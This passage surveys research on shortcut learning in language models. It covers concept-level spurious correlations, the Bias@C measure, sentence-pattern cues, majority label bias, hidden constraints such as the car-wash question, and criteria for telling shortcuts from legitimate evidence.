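A model uses a concept shortcut when it predicts a label from the subject of a text, whatever words express that subject. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Explore Spurious Correlations at the Concept Level in Language Models*, give the example of a classifier trained on reviews in which most mentions of food are positive. The classifier may label a new review positive because the review mentions "Thai steak", although the reviewer disliked the steak and the phrase never appeared in training. The same review calls another dish delicious, so a model could also get it wrong for other reasons. Showing that the subject affects the prediction requires many reviews and a way to compare them.

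Zhou, Tang and colleagues, who inserted "honestly" in Yelp reviews, are a different group. Their experiments with place names and beer reviews come later in this section.

### Labelling the subjects

Zhou, Xu and colleagues used reviews of shoes from Amazon, films from IMDB, businesses from Yelp and restaurants from the CeBaB dataset. They also used BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. CeBaB already had human labels for food, service and ambiance. For the other datasets, the researchers asked GPT-3.5 to name the concepts in each text and chose frequent ones they thought should not affect the answer, such as "music" for films and "size" for shoes. GPT-3.5 then marked which texts contained each concept in two separate runs, and the researchers kept only the texts on which the runs agreed.

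As a check, they had GPT-3.5 relabel "service" in CeBaB. Its labels matched the human labels 90.4% of the time, close to the 92.9% average agreement among five human annotators.

The chosen concepts may be relevant to the rating. In the shoe reviews, for example, the ten words most closely associated with "style" include "stylish" and "frumpy", which express an opinion as well as indicate the topic.

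### The Bias@C measure

Bias@C compares a model's accuracy on texts that contain a concept C with its accuracy on texts that don't, separately for each true label. For label i,

Δᵢ = (accuracy on texts with label i that contain C) − (accuracy on texts with label i that lack C).

With two labels,

Bias@C = Δ(positive) − Δ(negative).

For example, suppose a model correctly classifies 95% of positive reviews that mention food and 90% of those that don't, so Δ(positive) is 5. It correctly classifies 80% of negative reviews that mention food and 88% of those that don't, so Δ(negative) is −8. Bias@C is then 5 − (−8) = 13, which means that mentioning food makes the model more likely to predict "positive". If the labels are equally common, overall accuracy is 87.5% with food and 89% without. This 1.5-point difference understates the bias because the gain on positive reviews offsets much of the loss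 on negative ones.

A score of 0 means the concept shifts accuracy equally for both labels, and a negative score means it pushes the model towards "negative". A model that called every text with the concept positive and every other text negative would score 200. For datasets with five ratings, Bias@C averages the differences across all pairs of ratings.

Bias@C assumes that, within each label, texts with and without the concept are equally hard to classify. This may be false for "style". If positive reviews that mention style often contain "stylish", those reviews are easier to classify, and Bias@C goes up even for a model that uses only the reviewer's opinion.

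### Results for reviews

Zhou, Xu and colleagues fine-tuned DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT, and the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. They trained each model on the original data and, separately for each concept, on a skewed version. They made each skewed version by removing the texts that contained the concept and had the less common sentiment. For example, every remaining shoe review that mentioned color was positive, and every one that mentioned size was negative.

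They gave GPT-3.5 eight demonstrations in the prompt instead of fine-tuning it. In the skewed prompts, the four demonstrations with the concept all had one sentiment and the four without it had the other. In the balanced prompts, each group had an even mix of the two sentiments.

The table gives Bias@C for eight of the twelve review concepts, first with the original data or balanced prompts and then with the skewed ones.

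| Concept | DistilBERT | Llama 2 7B | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoes: size | 2.11 → −3.77 | −1.46 → −7.69 | 0.95 → −2.64 |
| Shoes: color | 1.38 → 14.99 | 3.87 → 7.93 | 9.46 → 10.99 |
| Shoes: style | 11.56 → 13.74 | 16.01 → 17.31 | 11.58 → 12.56 |
| IMDB: music | 12.07 → 8.25 | 5.35 → 6.65 | 6.40 → 5.45 |
| Yelp: food | 3.42 → 3.93 | 2.62 → 2.64 | 2.97 → 1.70 |
| Yelp: price | −0.32 → 5.62 | 0.32 → 0.78 | −0.87 → 1.17 |
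| CeBaB: food | −0.71 → 14.94 | 3.04 → 3.67 | 0.66 → 3.24 |
| CeBaB: ambiance | −0.90 → 7.02 | 0.41 → 1.35 | 2.58 → 2.21 |

The skewed data moved Bias@C in the expected direction by an average of 6.3 points for DistilBERT and 1.8 for Llama 2 across all twelve concepts. For GPT-3.5, the average was about 1 point across ten concepts, leaving out "service" in Yelp and CeBaB because the paper's text and table differ on which sentiment the prompts paired with it. Model size may not be the only reason Llama 2's score moved less than DistilBERT's, since the experimenters retrained all of DistilBERT's weights but trained only a small set of added weights for Llama 2. GPT-3.5 had only eight examples to learn from.

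"Color" gives clear evidence of a learned shortcut, because DistilBERT's score on the same test rose from 1.38 to 14.99 when only the training data changed. Skewed training data also lowered accuracy. With "food" in CeBaB, DistilBERT's accuracy fell from 74.1% to 58.1% on reviews that mentioned food and from 69.5% to 61.2% on the others. Part of this loss may come from less training data.

The high scores on the original data are harder to interpret. Zhou, Xu and colleagues attribute DistilBERT's 12.07 for "music" to the large share of positive reviews among those that mention music. But the score fell to 8.25 when they removed all the negative reviews in that group, even though this should have strengthened the shortcut. They also report scores between 11 and 16 for "style" in all three models before any skewing, even for GPT-3.5 with balanced prompts. They suggest that GPT-3.5 has a bias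 of its own that balanced prompts cannot remove. The scores may also be high because opinion words such as "stylish" make positive reviews about style easier to classify.

### Yes-or-no questions about countries and history

The largest effect was on BoolQ. In the skewed training data, every question about a country had the answer "no", or every question about history had the answer "yes".

| Model | Country | History |
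|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | −1.22 → −18.90 | 5.21 → 50.63 |
| Llama 2 7B | −9.72 → −9.67 | 0.82 → 2.73 |
| GPT-3.5 | −1.80 → −2.90 | −3.88 → −3.93 |

DistilBERT did only slightly better on this task than the 50% expected from guessing. Its accuracy was about 60% after training on the original 2,393 questions and between 55% and 58% after training on skewed data. Llama 2 scored between 67% and 81%, and GPT-3.5 between 82% and 84%. A concept may therefore influence a model's answers most when the model can use little other information, much as option order matters most on questions where a model's predictions are uncertain.

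### Similar words, similar internal representations

Language models represent words with related meanings by similar lists of numbers, called embeddings. Zhou, Xu and colleagues propose that a model learns a rule about food through this similarity, which is a simpler explanation than separate rules for "burger", "salsa" and hundreds of other words. If training teaches a model to link the embedding of "salsa" with "positive", the link will partly carry over to any word with a similar embedding, including one that never appeared in training.

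To test the first step of this explanation, they found the words most associated with each concept in the shoe reviews. They scored the association between a word t and a concept c by

PMI(t, c) = log [p(t, c) / (p(t) × p(c))],

where p(t) is the share of reviews containing the word, p(c) the share containing the concept and p(t, c) the share containing both. They put the top words through the fine-tuned DistilBERT and grouped them by the similarity of their embeddings. This produced four small clusters, each with words for a single concept. "Maroon" and "teal" are among the words for color, for example, and "small" and "sizing" among those for size.

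The clusters show that the model represents these words similarly, but not that it uses the similarity to predict a rating. In a second, more direct test of the model's behaviour, Zhou, Xu and colleagues took eight concepts, blanked out the ten words most associated with each in the training data, and retrained DistilBERT. The average absolute value of Bias@C fell only from 4.9 to 4.4, and for "color" it rose from 1.38 to 5.94. They conclude that the shortcut involves more than a few words, but the model could still have learned separate rules for the many words that remained.

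Adding examples worked better than removing words. GPT-3.5 added a concept to reviews that had the underrepresented sentiment, for example by inserting a sentence about a small cafe into a complaint about a zoo. Training on the enlarged data reduced the average to 2.7.

Newer evidence suggests that models represent a category as well as its members. *Signatures of semantic search in the activations of large language models* (2026) examined models as they listed members of categories. For example, Gemma 2 9B's internal activity corresponding to the label "sea animal" was higher while it was naming sea animals than while it was naming members of unrelated categories. The effect was strongest in the middle layers. Because the models were listing words rather than classifying texts, the experiment supports the proposed mechanism but does not show that the mechanism causes shortcuts.

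### Countries, cities and the boundary with single words

The best way to tell a concept shortcut from a set of lexicon shortcuts is to test the model on new words for the same concept, because only a concept shortcut can apply to words that were absent from training. The review experiments above don't separate the two, because the training and test reviews come from the same collections and share much of their vocabulary.

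Zhou, Tang and colleagues did isolate it, by opening each text with "I wrote this review in" and a place name. They paired countries with high ratings and cities with low ones, using the same scheme as for "honestly". The training texts named 150 countries and 60 cities, and the test texts named 46 other countries and 40 other cities. The table gives macro F1 on the ordinary test set, then on the anti-shortcut set, after training with the cue at full strength.

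| Model | Yelp | Emotions |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | .652 → .318 | .845 → .418 |
| Llama 2 7B | .459 → .416 | .740 → .721 |
| Llama 2 13B | .431 → .362 | .718 → .708 |
| Llama 3 8B | .689 → .671 | .778 → .767 |

BERT lost about as much on Yelp with unfamiliar place names (.33) as with the single word "honestly" (.31), so it must have learned something that the new country names share with the old ones. This could be their meaning or partly their form, since many country names have endings such as "-land" or "-stan".

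A separate analysis measured the direction of the effect with SHAP, a method that divides a model's prediction among the words of the input. In BERT's predictions for 100 Yelp reviews, parts of country names contributed an average of 0.19 towards the highest rating and −0.11 towards the lowest. Cities had the opposite effect, with averages of −0.11 towards the highest rating and 0.10 towards the lowest. Other words averaged close to zero.

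The Llama models lost much less. On the emotion data, they lost between .11 and .32 with "honestly" but at most .02 with place names. They may have ignored the opening sentence, or they may have learned rules about individual places in the training data that did not apply to new places. Testing them on the training names paired with the opposite ratings would separate these explanations, because only a model that had learned rules about individual names would do worse.

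Zhou, Tang and colleagues list this cue under word occurrence, while Song and colleagues list it under concept. Judged by the test of new words, BERT learned a concept shortcut, but the results do not show that the Llama models did.

*LECAT* (2026) is a framework for testing how language models learn categories. It makes a similar distinction, measuring memorised links between a category and a feature separately from generalisation to new examples of the category.

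### Aroma and palate in beer reviews

Zhou, Tang and colleagues also used reviews that rate a beer's aroma, appearance and palate (how it feels in the mouth) separately. The models had to predict the palate rating, which was 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1.0. In the first of two experiments, the cue was the mere mention of aroma. The experimenters added a comment about either aroma or appearance to each palate review, regardless of whether the comment was favourable. They added an aroma comment to none of the reviews rated 0.4, a third of those rated 0.6, two thirds of those rated 0.8 and all of those rated 1.0.

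In the other experiment, the cue was the opinion about aroma. Every palate review came with an aroma comment that had the same rating. But in the anti-shortcut set, the two higher palate ratings came with low aroma ratings, and the two lower ones came with high aroma ratings.

The table again gives macro F1 on the ordinary and then the anti-shortcut set, with training at full strength.

| Model | Mention of aroma | Opinion of aroma |
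|---|---|---|
| BERT | .786 → .658 | .905 → .694 |
| Llama 2 7B | .739 → .729 | .797 → .772 |
| Llama 2 13B | .779 → .759 | .788 → .699 |
| Llama 3 8B | .721 → .702 | .667 → .441 |

Llama 3 lost only .019 when the cue was the mention of aroma, but .226 when it was the opinion about aroma. It classified 70.0% of the reviews correctly when there was no added comment. Adding an aroma comment that agreed with the palate rating raised this to 77.9%, and adding one that disagreed lowered it to 50.1%.

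The two experiments do not compare the two kinds of cue fairly, because the opinion is a much better predictor. When the ratings are equally common, a model that used only the mention of aroma could get at most 50% right, by answering 1.0 for aroma and 0.4 for appearance, while one that used only the aroma rating could get 100%. Praise for a smell also resembles praise for a palate, so the model may have failed to separate the two opinions.

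A few exceptions in the training data greatly reduced the effect. When Zhou, Tang and colleagues lowered the strength of the opinion cue from 1 to 0.8, Llama 3's loss fell from .226 to .002 and BERT's from .211 to .056. Llama 3 could evidently tell the two opinions apart when the training data included exceptions to the cue.

The place names had barely affected A2R, which classifies a text from selected sentences, but the mention of aroma lowered its score by .188, more than BERT's drop of .128. One likely reason is that a comment on a beer's smell looks like a reason for a rating, unlike a sentence about where someone wrote a review.

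### Concept shortcuts in studies from 2025 and 2026

In *CURE*, Kocak, Yang and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to label the concepts in IMDB and Yelp reviews. They trained models on reviews whose concepts were strongly associated with a sentiment, then tested them on similar reviews and on reviews whose concepts were evenly split between positive and negative. RoBERTa's accuracy fell from 88.5% on the similar reviews to 78.8% on the evenly split ones for IMDB, and from 93.8% to 89.3% for Yelp. The evenly split reviews also covered different concepts, so unfamiliar subjects may account for part of the drop.

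Kocak and colleagues' remedy, CURE, trains a small network to remove information about the concept from the model's representation of a review while keeping the rest. It raised RoBERTa's accuracy on the balanced IMDB reviews from 78.8% to 83.5%. But it also raised accuracy on the skewed test from 88.5% to 89.7%, even though the shortcut helps there and removing it should have lowered accuracy. The extra network may therefore have improved the classifier in other ways. They also provide a setting that strengthens the influence of concepts, because they think some, such as humour in film reviews, can be worth using.

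In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct on CeBaB reviews in which all reviews that mentioned ambiance were rated 3 or 4 and all others were rated 0 to 2. The model's accuracy fell when they reversed this link in the test data. However, each prompt also listed the review's concepts by name, so the model could have learned a lexicon shortcut from the tag "ambiance". A second version used food as the cue and had no tags, so it is a better test of a concept shortcut.

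Their remedy was to state the shortcut in the training prompts and leave it out at test time. For example, they told the model during training that reviews in the ambiance category have higher sentiment. Stating the shortcut is meant to reduce the model's need to learn it as a general habit. The best prompt recovered most of the lost accuracy in the ambiance experiment, and the method also worked for food without tags. Prompts that named the wrong concept, such as shoe size, worked much less well on the ambiance data, so the remedy requires knowing the shortcut in advance.

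Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, taught the ambiance shortcut to seven open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. They then applied several forms of consistency training, which rewards a model for giving similar outputs across different samples or versions of a prompt. This had little overall effect on the shortcut. A model that always gives high ratings to reviews about ambiance is already consistent, so rewarding consistency does not push it to change. Africa and Mani excluded runs in which the model did not learn the shortcut, so their results do not show how readily the larger models learn it.

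## A sentence pattern tied to a subject, and other cues outside the five types

A model can use the subject of a text as a cue, and it can also infer the subject from a sentence's grammatical pattern. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) reports that models link certain sequences of parts of speech with certain subject areas, and that this link can override the meaning of the words. For example, "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" is nonsense, but it has the same sequence of adverb, verb, name and past participle as "Where is Paris located?" The model in the paper's example answered "France" to both.

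Such links can arise because instruction data often comes from fixed templates. FlanV2, a large instruction collection, writes each task's examples using a small set of prompt templates, so a prompt's wording can indicate its task.

### Five versions of a prompt

Shaib and colleagues compare five versions of each prompt.

| Version | Example | Sentence pattern | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact (wording from training) | Where is Paris located? | same | same |
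| Synonym | Whereabouts is Paris situated? | same | same |
| Antonym | Where is Paris undefined? | same | broken |
| Disfluent | Quickly sit Paris clouded? | same | broken |
| Paraphrase | Can you tell me where to find Paris? | different | same |

A model that relies on meaning should give the expected answer only to the exact, synonym and paraphrase versions, while one that relies on the pattern should give it to every version except the paraphrase.

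To control what the models had learned, they fine-tuned OLMo-2, a family of open models, on 21,606 examples built from Wikipedia facts. Each fact links two names by a relation such as country, genre or occupation, and each relation had its own sentence pattern. For the country relation, one input was "Paris is generally understood to have a fundamental association with" and the correct completion was "France". All the patterns were this vague so that no word, such as "located", would reveal the subject.

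They then put facts into patterns from other subject areas, such as a country fact in the pattern for genre. The table gives the share of correct answers first with a pattern from the fact's own area, then with one from another area.

| Model | Exact | Synonym | Antonym | Disfluent | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 1B | .93 → .42 | .91 → .40 | .90 → .41 | .24 → .25 | .53 → .44 |
| OLMo-2 7B | .92 → .51 | .91 → .43 | .90 → .49 | .22 → .27 | .75 → .63 |
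| OLMo-2 13B | .94 → .40 | .93 → .42 | .93 → .56 | .13 → .24 | .84 → .50 |

The 7B model's score on exact wordings fell from .92 to .51 when the pattern came from another subject area, and the larger model did no better. Some of the wrong answers fitted the pattern's usual subject. For example, when Catalonia was put into the pattern normally used to ask what kind of thing something is, the model answered "province" instead of "Spain".

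Within a subject area, antonym prompts scored almost as high as synonym prompts, which suggests that the sentence pattern mattered more than the meaning. But some of the antonym prompts hardly change the meaning. The one for countries reads "is specifically perceived to lack a superficial detachment with". Lacking a detachment from something means being connected to it, so "France" is still a sensible answer.

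The disfluent prompts are evidence against a pure part-of-speech rule, because they follow the pattern exactly, yet the models answered at most 24% of them correctly within an area. The "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" example is therefore not typical of these results. The antonym prompt for countries keeps small words such as "is" and "with", while the disfluent one replaces them, so the cue may be a sentence frame that includes these words.

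The vague prompts also make the cross-area errors hard to judge. If a sentence says only that Catalonia is associated with something, the answer could be a country or a category. The sentence pattern was the main clue to the relation, so it was useful for the models to learn. The experiment shows that models can learn such a link, but not that they would follow it when the wording makes the question clear.

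### Released models and the memorisation objection

Shaib and colleagues also tested released models on FlanV2 tasks, including NLI and tweet sentiment classification, and rewrote the instructions in the same ways. One antonym instruction was "What is not the attitude of this bulletin?", and GPT-4o mini still named the tweet's actual sentiment. The table shows the share of expected answers for "own" and "other" templates.

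| Model | Tweets, synonym | Tweets, antonym | NLI, synonym | NLI, antonym |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 7B | .85 → .48 | .46 → .33 | .61 → .46 | .35 → .29 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | .33 → .33 | .67 → .22 | .84 → .81 | .53 → .53 |
| GPT-4o mini | 1.00 → .44 | .50 → .44 | .53 → .22 | .58 → .41 |
| GPT-4o | .69 → .36 | .50 → .14 | .44 → .21 | .89 → .72 |

Most scores fell, but how the researchers sorted the templates makes a fall likely even without a shortcut. They could not see which templates each model had trained on, so they counted a template as a model's own for a given item if the model answered correctly with the exact wording, and as foreign if it did not. A model that fails with one wording will often fail with a close synonym too, perhaps because that wording is less clear. The groups also seem to have been very small, since all of Llama 4 Maverick's scores on tweets are multiples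 of a sixth or a ninth, which suggests six and nine prompts.

Memorised word pairs cannot fully explain the fine-tuned OLMo-2 models' answers. One objection to the whole approach is that a model may have memorised that Paris goes with France and may give that answer whatever the sentence. Shaib and colleagues reply that such a model would score high on all five versions, both in a fact's own area and in others. The OLMo-2 models' scores fell by about half when only the pattern changed.

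They suspect memorisation in Llama 4 Maverick, whose NLI scores hardly changed between templates. But it scored .84 and .81 on synonym prompts and only .53 on antonym prompts, and a model that had memorised the answers should do well on both. By their own criteria, Maverick looks more like a model that follows the instruction's meaning.

Only OLMo-2 is known to have been trained on these tasks, so Shaib and colleagues call the GPT-4o and Llama 4 results speculative. They did not test reasoning models, and no one seems to have published a replication that does. They also found that learned sentence patterns can affect whether a model refuses a harmful request.

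Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Chunky Post-Training*, report related errors in newer models. When they asked Claude Haiku 4.5 "Is 5+8=13?", it replied that this was incorrect and then gave 13 as the correct sum. They attribute such errors to the last stages of training, which combine many datasets that each teach one behaviour. If the prompts in one dataset share a phrasing, the model may link that phrasing with the behaviour.

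Murray and colleagues used a program to search for prompts that made models contradict the user without reason. The program kept 75 outputs for each model. Haiku 4.5 failed this way in 52% of them, GPT-5.1 in 23% and Claude Opus 4.5 in 9%. Because the program was looking for failures, these rates don't show how often the models fail in ordinary use. Small changes of phrasing reduced the failures only slightly, so the models were not reacting to one exact wording. The models are closed, so the researchers could not directly observe which feature of a prompt set off the behaviour.

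### How a sentence pattern differs from words, style and subject

A lexicon shortcut depends on particular words, but the fine-tuned models did almost as well on the synonym prompts as on the exact wording, even though the synonyms replaced most of the content words. In a concept shortcut, the subject is the cue, whereas here the model infers the subject area from the sentence pattern. The answer changed even though both prompts mentioned Catalonia.

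Of the five types, style is the closest to a sentence-pattern cue, because sentence structure is part of how a text is written. But a writer can use many sentence patterns while keeping the same register or imitating the same author. For example, "Where is Paris located?" and "Can you tell me where to find Paris?" are both plain modern English. A style shortcut also leads to a fixed label, such as a high rating, while a sentence pattern leads to a kind of answer, such as a country. The country pattern should produce "France" for Paris and "Spain" for Catalonia.

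### The other options and the commonest label

Song and colleagues use the term "group dynamics" for both the influence of the other options and the influence of the most common label in the demonstrations. These two effects have little in common, but neither depends on an option's position in the list.

The term comes from *Artifacts or Abduction* (Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger, 2024), which tested four models on multiple-choice options without the question. In 11 of 12 tests, the models scored higher than they would have by always choosing the most frequent answer letter, by up to 33 percentage points. The study also gives the example of choosing an odd number among even ones, as an illustration and not as a result.

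To find out whether the models compared options, Balepur and colleagues also showed them each option alone and asked whether it was true or false. If a model accepted k of the four options, it received

- 1/k if the correct option was among them,
- 0 if it was not,
- 0.25 if k was 0, as for a random guess.

On ARC (school science questions) and MMLU, models did better with all four options together than this score would predict, which suggests that they compared the options. On HellaSwag, where the task is to choose how a description continues, two of the three models in this comparison did better with single options. But a true-or-false answer doesn't show how plausible a model finds an option. A model that accepts two options gets half a point, even if it finds the correct one more plausible and would choose it from the full list. So part of the difference on ARC and MMLU could arise even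 if the models didn't compare options.

Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) report a clearer case in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*. They gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the options "car engine", "refrigerator", "frying pan" and "glass bottle" without the question, which asked what would best demonstrate an exothermic reaction. The model correctly chose the engine because it was the only item not found in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, which is also a correct answer, the model looked for a new odd one out and wrongly chose the bottle.

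This was one item, and models did not usually succeed through such reasoning. Without the questions, all 12 models in the study scored well above chance, and GPT-5 got 55.7% of the ARC items right. In written reasoning from three of the models, the more common strategies included recalling facts, ruling out false options and guessing the question. When a model guessed the question on ARC, its guess matched the original in meaning 83% of the time if it chose the right answer, compared with 9% if it chose a wrong one. Shallow cues were associated with wrong answers. Written reasoning may not show what determined an answer, though Balepur and colleagues found that another model could predict the chosen option from the reasoning more than 90% of the time.

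Favouring the most common label in the demonstrations is usually called majority label bias. *Surprise Calibration for Better In-Context Learning* (2025) traces the idea to work from 2021, which also found a preference for labels near the end of the prompt. Song and colleagues compare majority label bias to the A-not-B error in infants, who keep reaching for the place where they previously found a toy, even after watching someone hide it elsewhere.

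The effect persists in later models. *BiasICL* (2025) tested models that read both images and text on chest X-rays and photographs of skin lesions. With the number of demonstrations held constant, the models' positive diagnoses rose almost in proportion to the share of positive demonstrations. The same problem can affect a model that grades answers. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) changed only the balance of "yes" and "no" verdicts in a judge's examples, and reports that the resulting bias is directional rather than symmetric.

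Favoring the most common label in the prompt is reasonable for an unclear case if the demonstrations are a random sample of real cases, because their labels then show how common each outcome is. It becomes a shortcut when the balance of labels in the prompt differs from that of the cases to be judged.

### Skipping steps in a chain of reasoning

Some questions require a model to find one fact and use it to find another. To name the country where the author of *Hamlet* was born, for example, a model must first identify the author, unless it has learned to associate *Hamlet* directly with England. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, reports that accuracy without written steps fell almost threefold when researchers excluded questions that could be answered through such direct associations. The remaining questions may also involve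 less familiar facts, so losing the shortcut may not explain the whole drop.

In logic problems, the cue can be how often a statement occurs. Vompa and Tammet (2026), in *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers*, trained small models to decide whether a statement followed from a list of facts and rules. In their randomly generated problems, statements that occurred more often were more likely to follow (correlation 0.431). They added pairs of nearly identical problems with opposite answers, which reduced the correlation to 0.078. In models that had also learned to write out proofs, the added pairs raised the accuracy of direct answers by 7 to 9 points on problems with a different structure. In models that had not learned to write proofs, the gain was about 2 points or less in three of four tests.

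### The car wash and other hidden constraints

In February 2026, many people shared the question of whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Most chatbots recommended walking. A short distance is a good reason to walk to a café, but here it is overridden by the unstated constraint that the car has to be at the car wash. The cue is a quantity rather than a word or a subject, so it fits none of the five types.

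Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk* (not the group that studied option order), measured how distance affected the answers of seven open models. They varied it from 10 metres to 100 kilometres and calculated

s = log p(walk) − log p(drive),

which is positive when the model favours walking. They did the same for trips to a coffee shop. A model that treated the car's presence as essential would favour driving to the car wash at every distance. Instead, all seven models' scores fell with distance along a similar curve for both destinations, and the car wash only lowered the curve. Six of the models favoured walking at short range and switched to driving somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres.

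The seventh model, GPT-OSS-120B, favoured driving to the car wash at every distance. But it had only a weak preference for walking even to a coffee shop 10 metres away, so a small shift towards driving was enough to produce the correct answer. Its score still depended on distance, much like the other models' scores.

A correct answer to the car-wash question can therefore come from a general preference for driving. To detect this, Li and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of scenarios in which a small edit removes the constraint. For example, replacing "couch" with "lamp" makes the object light enough to carry. They measured how often a model chose the action the constraint requires, with and without the constraint. The difference is 1 for a model that always adapts correctly and 0 for one that ignores the constraint. The table shows five of their ten models, using July 2026 versions of those available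 only through an online service.

| Model | With constraint | Without constraint | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | .99 | .12 | .88 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | .18 | .82 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | .94 | .23 | .71 |
| GPT-5.4 | .92 | .31 | .61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | .80 | .39 | .41 |
| Human raters | .96 | .10 | .87 |

Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a constraint, but in 18% of trials it applied one that was absent, so it ranked first on the usual test and fourth on the paired one. The human figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers kept only scenarios on which most raters agreed.

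The models still had trouble when an object had to be at the destination. On average, the ten models chose the right action in 73% of these trials, compared with at least 92% for other kinds of constraint. When asked about a trip across the street to have new tyres fitted, they recommended driving only 46% of the time.

Prompts that seem to solve the problem may just make a model more cautious. Telling GPT-5.4 to list the necessary conditions first raised its score on a separate set of 500 prompts from 65.8% to 74.8%. On the paired scenarios, the same instruction barely changed its accuracy when the constraint was present, and made it apply the constraint 5 percentage points more often when it was absent. Only one of the twelve combinations of prompt and model in the main test produced a statistically significant improvement, and it was small.

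### Irrelevant conditions in maths problems

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SWEET*, used GPT-5.4 mini to add conditions irrelevant to the answer to maths problems from five benchmarks, then tested five open reasoning models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Average accuracy fell from 65.2% to 53.7%. The 32-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 75.4% to 66.4%, and an 8-billion-parameter model's from 60.0% to 46.1%.

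As with the padded NLI sentences, the drop alone does not show that the models use a shortcut, because the added text does not favour any particular answer. Fu and colleagues found two patterns in the written reasoning: over-integration, where a model uses the irrelevant condition in its solution, and overthinking, where it keeps rechecking and revising sound steps. Over-integration would make sense if the models had learned to use all the information in a maths problem, since most textbook problems include only what is needed.

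To test whether these patterns caused the errors, they compared the models' internal activity on problems with and without the added condition, using 20 pairs for each model. After they edited the weights that contributed most to the difference, the models solved 65.5% of the altered problems and 67.2% of the originals. The near-equal scores also suggest that the added conditions seldom changed the correct answer.

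One of the two edits, aimed at over-integration, cut the share of responses that repeated the irrelevant wording by 77.5%. A separate method, which limits how long a model reasons, raised accuracy on the altered problems from 53.7% to 62.4% without editing any weights. Much of the original loss in accuracy may therefore have come from overlong reasoning, and only part from a learned habit of using every condition.

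## When a cue is a shortcut and when it is legitimate evidence

When experimenters plant a cue such as "honestly", they decide in advance that it is irrelevant to the label. In ordinary data, nobody has decided which words are irrelevant, and many words that predict a label are legitimate evidence for it.

The words "amazing", "not", "pizza" and "Spielberg" might each predict whether a review is positive or negative. Most readers would accept "amazing" as evidence of a positive review and reject "pizza" and "Spielberg". "Not" is harder to classify, because a reader needs it to understand the review but cannot judge the review from it alone. Researchers have proposed several formal criteria for separating shortcuts from legitimate evidence, and these criteria give conflicting results for both "amazing" and "not".

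### Treating every predictive word as spurious

The strictest criterion comes from Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*. They argue that in language understanding, every correlation between a label and a single simple feature, such as a word, is spurious. They call a task a competency problem if, for every feature xᵢ and every label y,

p(y | xᵢ) = 1 / (number of labels).

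All labels should then be equally likely given any single word in the text, and only the way the words combine should determine the correct one.

By this standard, even "amazing" is a spurious cue in film reviews. Gardner and colleagues accept that the word is more common in positive reviews, but a competent speaker knows that it can also be negated or sarcastic, and would not judge a review by that word alone. They add that using the correlation is sensible if the goal is only to classify reviews accurately, but a problem if the goal is a machine that understands how language expresses an opinion.

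To explain how such correlations arise, they model data collection as a filter. Suppose a collector draws 100 positive and 100 negative texts that contain "amazing", and discards each negative one with probability r. All 100 positive texts remain, along with 100 × (1 − r) negative ones, so the share of positive texts is

p = 1 / (1 + (1 − r)) = 1 / (2 − r).

p is 1/2 if the collector discards nothing, 2/3 if the collector discards half of the negative texts, and 1 if the collector discards all of them. The formula does not include the size of the dataset, so collecting more data in the same way does not change the skew. Gardner and colleagues suggest only that the resulting data look similar, not that people literally work like this.

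### Testing a word for a link with a label

A small skew can also arise by chance. To tell the difference, Gardner and colleagues calculate

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀) / n),

where p̂ is the observed share of a word's occurrences that have a given label, p₀ is the share expected if the word carried no information, and n is the number of occurrences. For SNLI, with its three labels, p₀ is 1/3.

The study tested about 28,000 words from SNLI at the 1% significance level, where about 280 words would appear to predict a given label by chance alone. It therefore divided the significance level by the number of words, which raised the z-score needed for significance to about 5.

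Suppose a word goes with "neutral" 40% of the time. With 900 occurrences, z is about 4.2, which is too low for the test to flag the word. With 2,500, z is about 7.1 and the test flags it, because the larger sample gives stronger evidence that the same skew is real. A word that always goes with one label needs only about 13 occurrences to reach the threshold.

The test measures how certain a link is, not how useful it is for prediction. A word that appeared with one label 34% of the time would cross the threshold after 125,000 occurrences, although it would barely help a model predict the label.

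Many of the words the test flagged in SNLI are frequent but only modestly skewed. "For" and "to", for example, have the highest z for "neutral", and "there" has the highest for "entailment".

Gardner and colleagues tested whether a model uses these weaker cues by giving ALBERT, a 2019 relative of BERT, a single word as one sentence and leaving the other sentence empty. The model had been fine-tuned on SNLI. For each label, they compared the 50 words with the highest z to the 50 with the lowest. The model gave the label a higher probability for the high-z words, by 14.7 percentage points for entailment, 12.5 for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. The model had therefore learned the associations, but the test doesn't measure how much they matter in a full sentence pair, where the model has better evidence.

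Their analysis also applies to a common remedy, in which people make small edits to existing examples and relabel them. In theory, such edits remove a word's link with a label if they change the label about half the time. Edits to BoolQ's yes-or-no questions came close, changing the label 43% of the time for the median word, and almost no word in the edited questions still predicted the answer. Edits to IMDB film reviews changed the label every time, and the edited reviews had about as many predictive words as the originals. Presumably, the words the editors left unchanged now went with the opposite label.

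### What remains after balancing single words

A dataset can pass this test and still contain cues. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (Schwartz and Stanovsky, 2022) gives an example with a training set of four texts.

| Text | Label |
|---|---|
| very good | positive |
| very bad | negative |
| not good | negative |
| not bad | positive |

Suppose a training set labels "very good" and "not bad" positive, and "not good" and "very bad" negative. Each word occurs once with each label, so no single word predicts the label. But a model can memorise the four phrases, and it may then label "not very good" positive because that phrase contains "very good".

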